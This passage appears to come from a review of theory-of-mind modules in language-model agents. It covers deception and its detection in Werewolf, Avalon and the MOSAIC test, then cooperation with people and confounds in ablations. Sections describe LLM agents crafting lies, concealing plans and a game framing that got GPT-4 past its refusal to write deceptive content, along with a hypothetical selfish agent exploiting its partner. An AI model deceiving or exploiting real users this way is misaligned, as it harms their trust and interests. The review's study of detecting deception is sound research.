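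In Avalon, a good majority plays against an evil minority whose members know each other. A leader proposes a team for a quest and everyone votes on it. If the vote passes, each team member secretly supports or sabotages the quest. Good players always support it, while evil players may also support it to avoid suspicion. The good side has to complete most of the quests to win. In the full game, one good player, Merlin, knows who is evil, but the evil side can still win by working out who Merlin is and assassinating him. Merlin, though good, must therefore conceal what he knows while steering his team.

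Werewolf and Avalon are zero-sum between the two sides, so asking which side a module helps is more informative than asking whether it is exploitative. A villager can use a model of other players to infer their roles from what they say and how they vote. A werewolf already knows who is on which side, but can use a model of the villagers to work out what they suspect and how his next statement will change their suspicions.

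### A vote, a suspicion and a claim

Suppose Clara is the Seer in the seven-player game. Nobody has died yet, and she has learned that Dan is a werewolf. The second werewolf must be one of the other five players, so she gives each of them, including Ben, a probability of 1/5.

Clara announces what she knows and asks everyone to vote against Dan. Ben refuses. She thinks a werewolf would refuse with probability 0.6, to protect his partner, and an innocent player with probability 0.2, because he might doubt that she is really the Seer. By Bayes' rule,

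P(Ben is a werewolf | he refused) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 0.43

If Ben had voted against Dan, the same rule would have given 0.08/0.72, or about 0.11. A werewolf may therefore do better to vote against his partner even if he wants to save him, especially if the vote will pass anyway.

Ben is the second werewolf and has to explain himself. If he can estimate how Clara interprets different explanations, he can work out how suspicious each would make her before he speaks. The table compares two options, starting from her suspicion of 43%.

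| Ben's claim | Chance that a werewolf would say it | Chance that an innocent player would say it | Clara's suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is the Doctor | 30% | 20% | 53% |
| He was not sure that Clara was the Seer | 30% | 50% | 31% |

Ben should choose the second. Clara uses first-order theory of mind when she updates her beliefs, because she models how Ben behaves. Ben uses second-order theory of mind when he chooses, because he models what she believes about him.

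The excuse works only while Clara thinks innocent players use it more often than werewolves do. If she realizes that a werewolf would always use it, she raises her estimate of how often werewolves do so from 30% to 100%, and her suspicion rises to 60%. Saad and colleagues call this a reciprocal escalation, in which a deceiver reasons one order above the target and an investigator has to model how the deceiver models her.

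### Recursive contemplation in Avalon

In *Avalon's Game of Thoughts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) built both kinds of reasoning into a prompting method called recursive contemplation (ReCon), in which a language-model agent goes through five steps before it speaks.

1. It guesses every player's role from the discussion, its private information and its previous guesses.
2. It writes a private thought about the state of the game.
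3. It drafts a statement.
4. It considers how players in each role, good and evil, would perceive that draft.
5. It revises both the thought and the statement, and only the revised statement goes to the other players.

Wang and colleagues call the first step a first-order perspective transition and the fourth a second-order one, matching the numbering used here. The first step produces guesses about players' roles rather than their beliefs, but in Avalon a player's role largely determines what that player knows and wants.

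In one example, a leader proposes a team that includes an evil player. When chain-of-thought prompting asks the model playing Merlin only to reason step by step, it objects by announcing that it is Merlin. With ReCon, it expresses doubts about the player without revealing how it knows the player is evil.

In an ablation, Wang and colleagues removed the role guesses, the perspective check, the entire first stage (private thinking) or the entire second stage (revision). Each part contributed to the success rate of both good and evil players. The role guesses and perspective check made the most difference for good players, while the revision stage mattered more for evil players. Evil players already know who is on their side, so they gain less from guessing roles and more from correcting statements that would give them away.

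The opponents differed between these tests, however. ReCon's good players faced evil players using chain-of-thought prompting, while its evil players faced good players using ReCon. How much each part matters may therefore depend on the opponent as well as the role.

GPT-4 also compared more than 2,300 statements written for players on the good side in 20 games. It rated ReCon's statements above those from chain-of-thought prompting on all six criteria, including logic, persuasiveness and concealment of private information. Removing either perspective step from the full method lowered every score. But adding a perspective step to an agent with only one of the two stages made concealment worse. An agent that writes down its suspicions could reveal more by accident, so it apparently needs both to think privately and to review its statement before making it.

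Wang and colleagues give these success rates for games in which both sides used the same method.

| Method on both sides | Good side | Evil side |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 15.0% | 85.0% |
| ReCon | 19.4% | 70.6% |

They conclude that ReCon helps players detect deception more than it helps them deceive. The second row doesn't add up to 100%, even though one side wins every completed game, so either some games did not finish or one figure is wrong. If every game finished and the evil side's 70.6% is right, the good side won 29.4%. In each case, the good side did better when both sides had ReCon than when neither did.

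But the deceivers also seem to have gained a great deal. In a separate test of speaking style, ReCon had a success rate of 83.3%. Wang and colleagues do not say which side this was, but it was probably the good side against chain-of-thought opponents, because ReCon's evil players won 70.6% of their games. If so, giving ReCon only to the good side raised that side's success rate from 15% to about 83%, and most of this gain disappeared when the evil side had ReCon too. Detectors would then benefit greatly from the module only until deceivers adopted it.

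### Deducing roles in Werewolf

Xu and colleagues gave their Werewolf agents an explicit component for deducing roles. A language model guesses each player's role, rates that player's reliability from 1 to 10 and cites the evidence for its judgement. The agent records statements from players rated above 6 as potential truths and statements from other players as potential deceptions. It drops statements it never cites as evidence.

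The language model then proposes several possible actions, and a smaller network, trained by reinforcement learning against a varied population of agents, chooses one. Xu and colleagues separated the two tasks because good reasoning did not reliably lead to good choices. In 100 independent games of Rock, Paper, Scissors, GPT-4 correctly concluded every time that it should choose each move with equal probability. It still chose rock too often, so an opponent could have beaten it on average by always playing paper. Riemer and colleagues found a similar gap between predicting a partner's behavior and responding well to it. Choosing some actions too often is a weakness in Werewolf because opponents can exploit any regular habit.

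The trained agents had the highest win rate against every opponent in a round-robin tournament with four other kinds of language-model agent, including ReCon. In games with people, they won about as often as average human players, both as teammates and as opponents. Xu and colleagues also report that ablations support the design's key components.

The tournament does not show how much role deduction contributed, because the agents also had a wider choice of actions and a trained policy. The role-deduction component is also more useful to villagers than to werewolves. A werewolf can use it to find the Seer and the Doctor, but the component does not estimate what the other players believe about the agent, which Ben needed to know to choose his excuse. The trained policy may learn which claims work without explicitly estimating those beliefs.

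### Helping and misleading with the same module

Werewolf and Avalon give the two sides different information and different tasks, which makes it hard to compare what a module does for each. Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, kept the task the same and changed only whether the agent should help or mislead. In their test, MOSAIC, two agents share a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. The first agent knows which one, and the second has to work it out from the first's movements, gaze, facial expressions and answers to three questions. After ten rounds, the box closer to the second agent opens.

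The researchers also varied the first agent's order of theory of mind. At order zero, it was supposed to act on its own preferences without considering how the other agent would interpret them. At order one, it was supposed to model the other agent's beliefs and try to influence them. An order-zero agent that wants to mislead should therefore walk towards the reward and reveal its location, while an order-one agent should lead the other agent to the empty box.

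Eleven vision-language models played 50 games in each of the four conditions. None produced the expected outcome more often than chance in any condition. Changing the order of theory of mind had no reliable effect on their movements, gaze, expressions or results, whether they were supposed to help or mislead.

Some models failed to send useful signals. Qwen3-VL 4B mostly moved towards the reward even when it was supposed to model the other agent and mislead it. Others failed to use the signals they received. InternVL3.5 14B signalled the right box clearly when it was helping, but the second agent's choices were almost unrelated to those signals. In one game with Qwen3-VL 8B, the first agent correctly said which box held the reward. The second agent acknowledged this but did not update its recorded preferences or go to that box.

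PCM-LLM, an earlier system by the same researchers, did much better. It combines a language model with an explicit theory-of-mind module and a hand-designed model of beliefs, emotions and movement. The table shows how often the second agent ended at the box with the reward.

| First agent's aim | Order zero | Order one |
|---|---|---|
| Help the other agent | 90% | 84% |
| Mislead the other agent | 92% | At most 30% |

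In the bottom-right condition, the second agent chose the empty box in 70% of games. The other 30% include any games in which it chose neither box.

Modelling the other agent's beliefs did not make a helper more effective, because a helper can simply walk to the right box and the other agent can follow. But it took a misleading agent from almost always failing to often succeeding. The other agent scores 1 for the right box, −1 for the wrong one and 0 for neither, and its average score fell by at least 1.24 points when the misleading agent modelled its beliefs. The misleading agent's score is the reverse, so it gained the same amount.

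In one successful deception, the first agent moved towards the box with the reward but displayed a negative expression, which made that box look unattractive. It later said it preferred the other box, which was empty. The second agent's recorded preference shifted steadily towards the empty box, and the agent went there.

When PCM-LLM modelled the other agent, it produced the expected outcome in 84% of the games where it tried to help and 70% of those where it tried to mislead. With 50 games in each condition, the difference could be due to chance, and Yan and colleagues found no significant effect of the aim on this measure. PCM-LLM therefore acted on its reasoning about beliefs both when helping and when misleading, but it needed that reasoning only to mislead.

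Comparing PCM-LLM with the vision-language models does not isolate the effect of the module, because the systems differ in most other ways. The vision-language models had no separate module, only a prompt with a number for the order of theory of mind and an instruction to match the complexity of their strategy to it. They may have failed to understand the instruction, to infer the other agent's beliefs or to control the virtual body.

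Yan and colleagues then trained two InternVL models to imitate PCM-LLM's individual actions. Both became worse at helping. The 8-billion-parameter model improved at misleading, from about 0.4 to 0.7 on the main measure, but its second agent tended to go against the first agent's signals in every condition. The higher score may therefore reflect a habit of choosing the opposite box rather than skilled deception. The study tested no people and no vision-language models with more than 15 billion parameters.

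### Training a model to detect deception

MOSAIC varied the theory of mind of the agent sending signals, but not of the agent deciding whether to believe them. AVCORP, a collection of 250 Avalon games with 5,000 statements, focuses on deciding whom to believe. Each game has three good players, two evil players and no special roles. One good player, the Investigator, tries to identify the evil pair.

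After each round, the Investigator's record contains a good and an evil explanation of each player's behaviour, a level of suspicion and an estimate of what that player believes. For strongly suspected players, it adds what they want the Investigator to believe and why. The record ends with a statement to the group and a list of suspects.

Language models wrote almost all the dialogue, following 37 tactics for honest and deceptive speech. Some of the deceptive tactics are lies, but others use true statements to distract from something important. A detector that only checks facts would miss these, so detectors also have to consider why a player says something.

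The finished records listed exactly the right two players in 93.2% of games, compared with 16.7% for picking two of the four candidates at random. In the 238 games where the quest results did not determine the pair, the records were right in 92.9%, compared with 28.9% for guessing among the pairs consistent with those results. The dialogue therefore contained a lot of useful evidence.

But the selection process inflates this accuracy. A language model wrote two records for each round without seeing the true roles, and another model then chose between them. When both records met all its criteria, which happened in 79.1% of cases, it chose the one closer to the true roles.

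The records were also more accurate when the evil side won. They identified both evil players in 133 of 135 such games, compared with 100 of 115 games that the good side won. Evil players have to sabotage three quests to win, which leaves more evidence. In several of the games where the records were wrong, evil players had avoided suspicion by letting a quest succeed.

Saad and colleagues used the records to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Some versions learned to write only the Investigator's record, and others also learned to label each speaker's tactic. The table gives the share of games in which the final verdict named both evil players and nobody else. The human games are 20 recorded games of Avalon among six people.

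| Detector | 25 AVCORP games | 20 human games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, record only, untrained | 24% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B, record only, trained | 64% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B, record and tactics, untrained | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, record and tactics, trained | 72% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | – |
| Two candidates at random | 16.7% | 10% |

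The rows for trained models use the better of two sets of training rewards. The best detector matched Claude Opus 5.5 on games from the same collection. With only 25 games, 72% and 64% differ by two verdicts.

Training helped less on human games. The version that wrote only the record was no better at naming the exact pair than before training. When Saad and colleagues scored every round and gave credit for partly correct answers, all the trained versions beat the untrained model, mainly because they caught more evil players, but they also accused more people. Across the record-only versions, training raised the share of evil players caught from 37% to 58–69%, while the share of accusations that were correct fell from 62.5% to 49–58%.

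Writing down beliefs was not enough to produce accurate verdicts. Under the first set of rewards, the model earned credit for completing its explanations and assigning suspicion levels, as well as for the final verdict. The second set instead rewarded it for judging correctly who was good or evil and for suspecting evil players more than good ones. The record-only detector filled in the same belief fields under both sets, but its accuracy on AVCORP games was 33.3% with the first and 64% with the second. All the detectors and larger models in the table had to fill in these fields, so the experiment does not show whether the fields helped.

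AVCORP also provides little evidence that detecting deception lets players resist it. The researchers fixed the result of each quest in advance and made every proposed team win its vote, so the Investigator's suspicions could not change who won. A detector might also identify a liar but fail to persuade the rest of the group.

An agent may be able to protect itself from deception without inferring what a speaker believes. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a method for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. The method extracts the agreement a player proposes and assesses it using estimates of the agents' future rewards. It detected human deception with high precision, whereas a language-model approach wrongly flagged many true messages.

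### Whether deceivers or detectors gain more

These experiments do not show that theory-of-mind modules generally favour either side. ReCon seems to have favoured the good players when everyone had it, while PCM-LLM's module made successful deception possible and did not improve honest communication. Part of the difference comes from baseline performance. Avalon's good players lost 85% of games without ReCon, so they had much room to improve. In MOSAIC, the second agent already found the reward more than 90% of the time when the first agent could not deceive it.

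Werewolves already know who the other werewolves are, so a module that guesses roles helps the villagers more. A second-order module, which predicts how others will interpret a statement, is not specifically a deception module. It can help a werewolf choose a lie, but it can also help the Seer persuade the group or Merlin hide his identity.

The fairest comparison would use the same language model throughout and give the module to neither side, to each side alone and to both. Wang and colleagues came close, but they did not test evil players with ReCon against good players without it. That condition would show how much the module helps deceivers when their targets lack it. Researchers would also have to record false accusations, because a detector can catch more werewolves by suspecting more players.

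### Deception that the rules require

An agent that lies when it plays a werewolf shows that it can deceive, but not that it is inclined to. The designers assigned it a role in which honesty usually means losing, and the other players have agreed to a game that involves lying. In AVCORP, the researchers assigned most speakers a tactic in the first round, and GPT-5.2 chose the later tactics to suit the state of the game. The frequency of lies there is weak evidence of how often a model would lie without an assigned tactic.

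Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 refused to write deceptive content when asked directly but used the same deceptive logic as a player in Avalon. They interpret this as a way around its safety training, which may have taught it to avoid certain content but not the reasoning behind it. But the model may also have treated a bluff in a game as acceptable, as most people would. Comparing a refusal outside the game with a lie inside it can't distinguish between these explanations, because the game changes both the purpose of the message and whether the listener has consented to being deceived.

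Failure to deceive is equally hard to interpret. The prompt in MOSAIC says that an agent with a negative preference towards its partner "may mislead" them, which permits deception but doesn't require it. When a vision-language model gave the reward away, this was better evidence of incompetence than of honesty, because the same models also failed to guide their partners reliably when they were supposed to help.

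ReCon's private thoughts give some information about an agent's intentions. In one game, Morgana, an evil player, left her ally off a proposed team to win the good side's trust. The agent stated this plan in its private thoughts under ReCon but did not disclose it with chain-of-thought prompting. Wang and colleagues found that such thoughts generally matched the agents' interests in the game, but acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the thoughts are genuine. A written plan also does not show whether the agent would have chosen to deceive if its role had not called for it.

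A test of whether an agent is inclined to deceive would have to let it succeed honestly. Researchers could give it 10 points for an honest strategy and vary the reward for a deceptive one from 8 to 12, without assigning it a deceptive role. If the agent deceived its partner only when deception earned more than 10 points, it would be following the reward, but the reward could not explain deception at 8 points. Running the same test with and without a theory-of-mind module would show whether the module changes how often the agent chooses to deceive, as well as how often it succeeds.

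## Agents that model human partners in cooperative tasks

An agent in a joint task with a person can assume that both want the same outcome, so it doesn't have to work out who is against it, as it would in a hidden-role game. But it still has to predict how the person will pursue that outcome. Agents that have only played with copies of themselves are often bad at this.

### Why self-play fails with people

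*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares what happens in two kinds of game when an agent expects a person to play perfectly. In a zero-sum game, the person's mistakes can only help the agent. In the paper's example, it expects 3 points and gets 7. When the payoff is shared, the same expectation can lower both players' scores. The agent makes a move that would earn 8 points if the person gave the best reply, but the person does something else and both get 1.

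Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it for 20 points, which count for both.

The researchers recorded people playing together, with 12 to 17 usable games for each of five kitchen layouts, and trained a network to copy the players' moves. They then trained a reinforcement learner with this human model as its partner. For comparison, they trained one agent by self-play and another in a population of learning agents. They tested the agents with a simulated person, based on recordings they had held back from training. The two comparison agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the simulated person they struggled to match an agent that merely copied human moves. The agent trained with the human model did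 much better.

Sixty people then played all five layouts, each with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the human model outscored both others in three layouts and about matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that people reduced the gap by learning to work around the other agents' habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, those agents usually kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model tended to carry onions along whichever route the person chose.

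This agent did not have a theory-of-mind module in the sense used here, because it trained with the human model but did not use it to predict its partner during play. Carroll and colleagues also built planners that used a human model to predict their partner. These planners did well when they had an exact model of the simulated person, but got stuck in loops when the model was approximate.

The agent may also have improved simply because it met more varied behaviour in training. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely because training in a population did not solve the problem, but they do not rule it out. Later researchers have tried to make training partners more varied. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with many self-play partners, saved at different stages of their training so that some are skilled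 and others clumsy. The paper's own method generates new partners from a learned model, which can also be trained on human data.

Simulated people are still imperfect substitutes for real ones. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared models that imitate human players with recordings of the original human play in three of the layouts, and found that the models did not cover the full range of what people did.

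### A planner that infers what the person is doing

Lim and colleagues tested an explicit module with people in a similar cooking game. Both versions of their agent chose the next sub-task by weighing its importance against the number of steps needed to reach it. The version with the module also applied Bayes' rule to its partner's last move to infer which sub-task the partner was heading for. If that was the sub-task the agent wanted and the partner was closer to it, the agent chose a different one.

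Of the 111 participants, 27 played with the agent without the module, 28 played with the agent that had it, and the other 56 played in pairs. They played five kitchens for 500 steps each and were not allowed to communicate. A soup was worth 150 points, minus one for every step since the order appeared.

Teams of one person and one agent scored 121.8 more points per game on average when the agent had the module (95% confidence interval 69.7 to 173.9). That gain is a little less than one promptly served soup is worth. Pairs of people scored highest.

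The module helped less when the partner was another agent, adding 60.9 points if the partner also had the module and 26.8 if it did not. The benefit may have been largest with people because a person can also notice what the agent is doing and adapt. The module helped most in kitchens where the sub-tasks were far apart, since two cooks who go for the same onion waste more steps there.

Because the two versions of the agent had the same planner, this is good evidence that the module improved teamwork with people, but weaker evidence that the agent needed theory of mind. Lim and colleagues point out that their rule amounts to leaving a job to whoever is closer, and they did not test an agent that used distance alone. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar criticism of ASIST, a US defence research programme. Its AI helpers were meant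 to use theory of mind, but they could complete the tasks without it, perhaps even optimally. The paper recommends tasks in which the partners have different information and the situation is complex enough to require theory of mind.

Lim and colleagues report scores but no ratings from participants, so their study does not show whether people thought the agent with the module was a better partner.

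### Team scores and feeling understood

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured both scores and participants' opinions. They had 68 people play a real-time burger-making game with an agent running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Every 75 steps of a 500-step game, the agent's theory-of-mind module summarized the person's habits and plans and suggested how the agent should adapt.

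Each person played three games with the module on and three with it off, without knowing how the two agents differed. The researchers also divided people into four groups according to who could send messages. The table shows each group's averages, first without the module and then with it. The team score is a person's best score in the three games, and the rating is how strongly people agreed, on a scale of 1 to 5, that the agent understood them.

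| Who could send messages | Best team score | Felt understood |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 → 165.0 | 3.75 → 3.94 |
| Only the person | 175.6 → 168.5 | 4.00 → 3.59 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 → 169.7 | 3.47 → 3.59 |
| Nobody | 177.2 → 180.8 | 3.44 → 3.83 |

The module did not significantly affect team scores. Across all 68 people, the average was 171.5 without it and 171.3 with it.

Zhang and colleagues report that people in every group felt better understood when the module was on, by about a third of a standard deviation overall. But in their table, people felt less understood with the module when only the person could send messages, and the average across all participants rose only from 3.66 to 3.74. These averages seem to include just one rating per person for each agent, so the statistical test may have used more of the data.

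In three of the four groups, people also agreed less strongly that they and the agent were working towards the same goal when the module was on. Most participants noticed a difference between the two agents but could not accurately identify which one understood people better. Overall, the module did not improve team performance, and the evidence that it made people feel understood is mixed.

The module looked more useful when the agent's partner was a fixed program. The agent averaged 136 points over ten games with the module and 115.5 over ten games without it. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant improvement but report no test, and a standard t-test on their figures gives a p-value of about 0.12.

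If the module does help with a fixed partner, people may have cancelled out its advantage by adapting to both agents. Participants said they watched the agent and adjusted their own actions. The module also had few chances to make a difference, since it ran only six times a game and pre-set rules handled much of the cooking.

Messaging did not help either, as teams did best when nobody could send messages. Most people who could send them sent fewer than one per game on average, and participants said that messaging added to their workload.

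The same group reports better results with a later agent, described in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It combines a fast rule-based controller with a language model that infers the person's habits in the background. The agent scored higher with people than other language-model designs did, and people thought more highly of it. The group credits the theory-of-mind module and a second component that reviews the agent's own play, but comparing whole designs does not show how much either contributed.

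People may also fail to notice an improvement that other measures detect. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied four techniques for improving theory of mind to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Two used prompts and two used further training, although the researchers could apply only one of the training methods to GPT-4o. All four techniques raised the models' scores on standard theory-of-mind tests.

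None of the techniques produced a statistically significant improvement when the models helped simulated users with school subjects, programming or editing. GPT-4o's overall accuracy on the school subjects was 83.2% without the techniques and between 82.6% and 83.4% with them. One of the training methods lowered Llama's accuracy in physics by 6.6 percentage points.

The techniques helped more in counselling conversations, where GPT-4o's ratings improved significantly. But both training methods significantly lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct. In a separate study, 100 people each discussed a problem such as a job crisis and ranked anonymous replies from different versions of a model. Gong and colleagues conclude that the improvements were often too subtle for users to notice.

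### Working out what an instruction means

An assistant also needs to predict what a person wants when an instruction leaves something out. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tests this ability in a grid world of locked doors, coloured keys and gems. The agent watches a simulated person move, reads an instruction and plans how to help the person reach a gem.

In one example, the person walks up to a red door and asks the agent for the red key. The gem they seem to want is behind both the red door and a yellow one, so the agent should bring both keys. An agent that takes the request literally brings only the red key, and the person gets stuck at the yellow door.

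The test had 20 scenarios: 8 with clear instructions, 6 with incomplete ones and 6 with ambiguous ones. Three language models tried them with two prompts. The shorter prompt included two worked problems. The longer one had seven worked examples of the reasoning and some extra rules, including an instruction to apply theory of mind. For comparison, 52 people did the agent's job in ten scenarios each, given the same information as the shorter prompt. The table shows the models' results with the shorter prompt and then the longer one.

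| Who acted as the agent | Identified the person's goal | Put the whole plan in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% → 85% | 25% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% → 80% | 55% → 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5% → 30% | 5% → 30% |
| People | 80% | 71% |

Saad and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed comparably to people when given the longer prompt, but that prompt included examples and rules that people did not have. When people and models had the same information, people scored higher than all three models. GPT-4o's five-point lead over people in identifying goals amounts to one of the 20 scenarios. Of the three models, only GPT-4o improved by a statistically significant amount with the longer prompt.

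Understanding the goal did not always lead to better actions. DeepSeek-R1 identified the goal more often with the longer prompt, but its score for choosing the best actions stayed at 73.5%. In one scenario, the person needed two red keys. With either prompt, DeepSeek-R1 brought only the nearer one and wrongly claimed that walls blocked the way to the other.

This experiment does not isolate theory of mind, because both prompts asked the model to infer the person's goal and the longer one added several kinds of help at once. It also does not show how people respond to such an assistant. The simulated person could not correct a misunderstanding, complain about a wrong key or learn to give clearer instructions.

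### What a shared score cannot test

In the cooking games, the agent and the person shared one score. The assistants had no payoff of their own that could conflict with the user's. These tasks can therefore test whether a module is useful, but not whether it would make an agent exploitative. A higher team score does not favour the cooperation, exploitation or reward view, because all three are consistent with a module that helps when interests are fully shared.

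A team score can also be a poor measure of teamwork. An agent that cooks well by itself may raise the score without responding to its partner. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) describes an Overcooked study that therefore asked 31 people to rate both whether their partner responded to their attempts to work together and whether it helped deliver the soup. A good score may also depend on extra effort by the person, such as constantly moving out of the way of an agent that doesn't yield. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a study that asked people about workload and trust after each four-minute game.

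A small change to the payoffs would give the agent a reason to exploit the person. Suppose the player who serves a soup gets 15 points and the other gets 5. Near the end of a game, the agent's module correctly predicts that the person is about to serve the last soup. The agent in the study by Lim and colleagues would leave the soup to the person if the person was closer. A selfish agent that could get there first would gain 10 points by taking it, and the person would lose 10. The team would earn 20 points either way, so researchers could not tell the two agents apart by team score.

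Researchers could randomly assign people to an agent with or without a theory-of-mind module, keep the agent's goal the same, and record each player's payoff. Neither the negotiation experiment by de Weerd and colleagues nor the repeated games that people played against GPT-4 fully met these conditions.

The researchers would also need to ask people to rate how well understood they felt, and keep those ratings separate from the payoffs. An agent that accurately predicts a person's wishes could seem considerate while taking most of the points, so a high rating would be a warning sign if the person earned less than people paired with the other agent.

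Trust is harder to measure, because people may not notice the agent taking advantage of them during the game. Researchers could measure it twice, before and after telling people what both players had earned. Each time, the person could receive 10 points and decide how many to give the agent. The agent would receive three times that amount and choose how much to return. If people gave much less the second time, they had probably misjudged the agent during the game. The amount the agent returned would show whether it deserved the remaining trust.

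## Whether the theory-of-mind component causes the measured effects

An ablation compares an agent that has a theory-of-mind module with one that does not. Differences in their behavior can be attributed to the module only if the agents are otherwise the same. This is sometimes true of reinforcement learners. LOLA without its extra term, for example, is identical to a naive learner. In language-model agents, adding a module usually also makes the model write more and gives it more instructions, and either change can alter how it plays.

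### Extra text and extra model calls

A model that writes a prediction before it moves does more computation, regardless of the prediction's content. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, show how large an effect this extra computation could have. They had four open models play 50-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of themselves, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The three larger models (32 to 72 billion parameters) cooperated in every round when asked for a one-word answer. When they had to think step by step first, their cooperation rates fell to roughly 0%, 22% and 15%, and both players' payoffs fell from 3 points a round towards 1.

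This drop would have looked like an effect of theory of mind if the longer prompt had asked for a prediction of the partner's move. It may in fact be one, because the system prompt in both conditions told the models to think carefully about the opponent's likely strategy, and only the longer answer gave them room to write about it. The design cannot separate the effect of reasoning about the opponent from the effect of reasoning in general.

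A placebo step would help rule out length alone as the cause of any difference between the agents. The agent without the module would make the same number of model calls and write equally long answers, but for a different task, such as summarizing the rules.

Longer answers can also cause technical errors. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun audited their own benchmark, they found that a limit of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) had cut some models off before they gave an answer, and the program had silently recorded a fixed move instead. The error invalidated their published results for one model, Kimi K2, and affected all four types of game. In a word-matching game, 35.7% of the recorded moves were artefacts. An agent with a module writes more, so it would reach such a limit more often. If the substituted move were "cooperate", the module would seem to make the agent more cooperative. Researchers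 can prevent this by recording which answers were valid and setting a limit that lets agents with and without the module finish their answers.

### Reasoning models in public goods games

General reasoning is harder to rule out, because a model that reasons well about a game will probably consider the other players. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, compared conventional language models with models trained to reason at length before answering. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. Before contributing, each agent chose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. A punishment cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

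The last column gives the average payoff per round, which would be 52 if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
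| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The five reasoning versions at the bottom all contributed less than the conventional models. But within o3-mini, contributions rose with reasoning effort, the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning itself made models selfish. The results for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini each come from a single run. Payoffs do not separate reasoning models from conventional ones as neatly as contributions do, since GPT-4o mini earned less than o1-preview despite contributing much more.

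The comparison is also between models that differ in training and size as well as in how much they reason. The conventional models had to justify their decisions in writing, so they did some reasoning too.

Even an experiment that isolated the effect of reasoning would not show that modelling other players has an effect. If all seven agents are in the same group, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to its owner. Withholding all 20 therefore saves about 15.4 tokens, and a model can work this out without predicting anyone's behaviour. Predictions matter once other agents can punish. If each of the other six spends 1 token on punishing a free-rider, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, more than it saved. Predicting how others will react can therefore favour contributing, even though reasoning about payoffs alone favours free-riding here.

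### CoopEval and the rules of the game

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six model versions in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other social dilemmas. In one-shot games, all the recent models defected nearly always, whether or not they reasoned at length. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the fourth, a public goods game.

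They then changed the rules in ways that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common.

| Rules | How they work | Equal mix of models | After selection |
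|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot dilemma | Players choose once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again with probability 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | Partners change, but players see a partner's recent games | 0.32 | – |
| Extended reputation | Players also see the records of the partner's past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
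| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on their moves | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation worked best, perhaps partly because they can reduce the need to predict a partner. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. If a contract makes anyone who defects pay the other player 2 points, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does. Reputation requires players to interpret a stranger's record, and the models mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of their justifications under that mechanism. The average payoff was lower with extended records, which gave the models more information about their partners, but the margins of error overlap.

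Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same with and without reasoning. Its average score was 0.09 with reasoning and 0.13 without in one-shot games, 0.63 and 0.65 in repeated games, and 0.87 and 0.85 in games with mediation. These differences are all within the margins of error. The scores cover only Gemini's own payoff, so a change in its partners' earnings would not appear in them.

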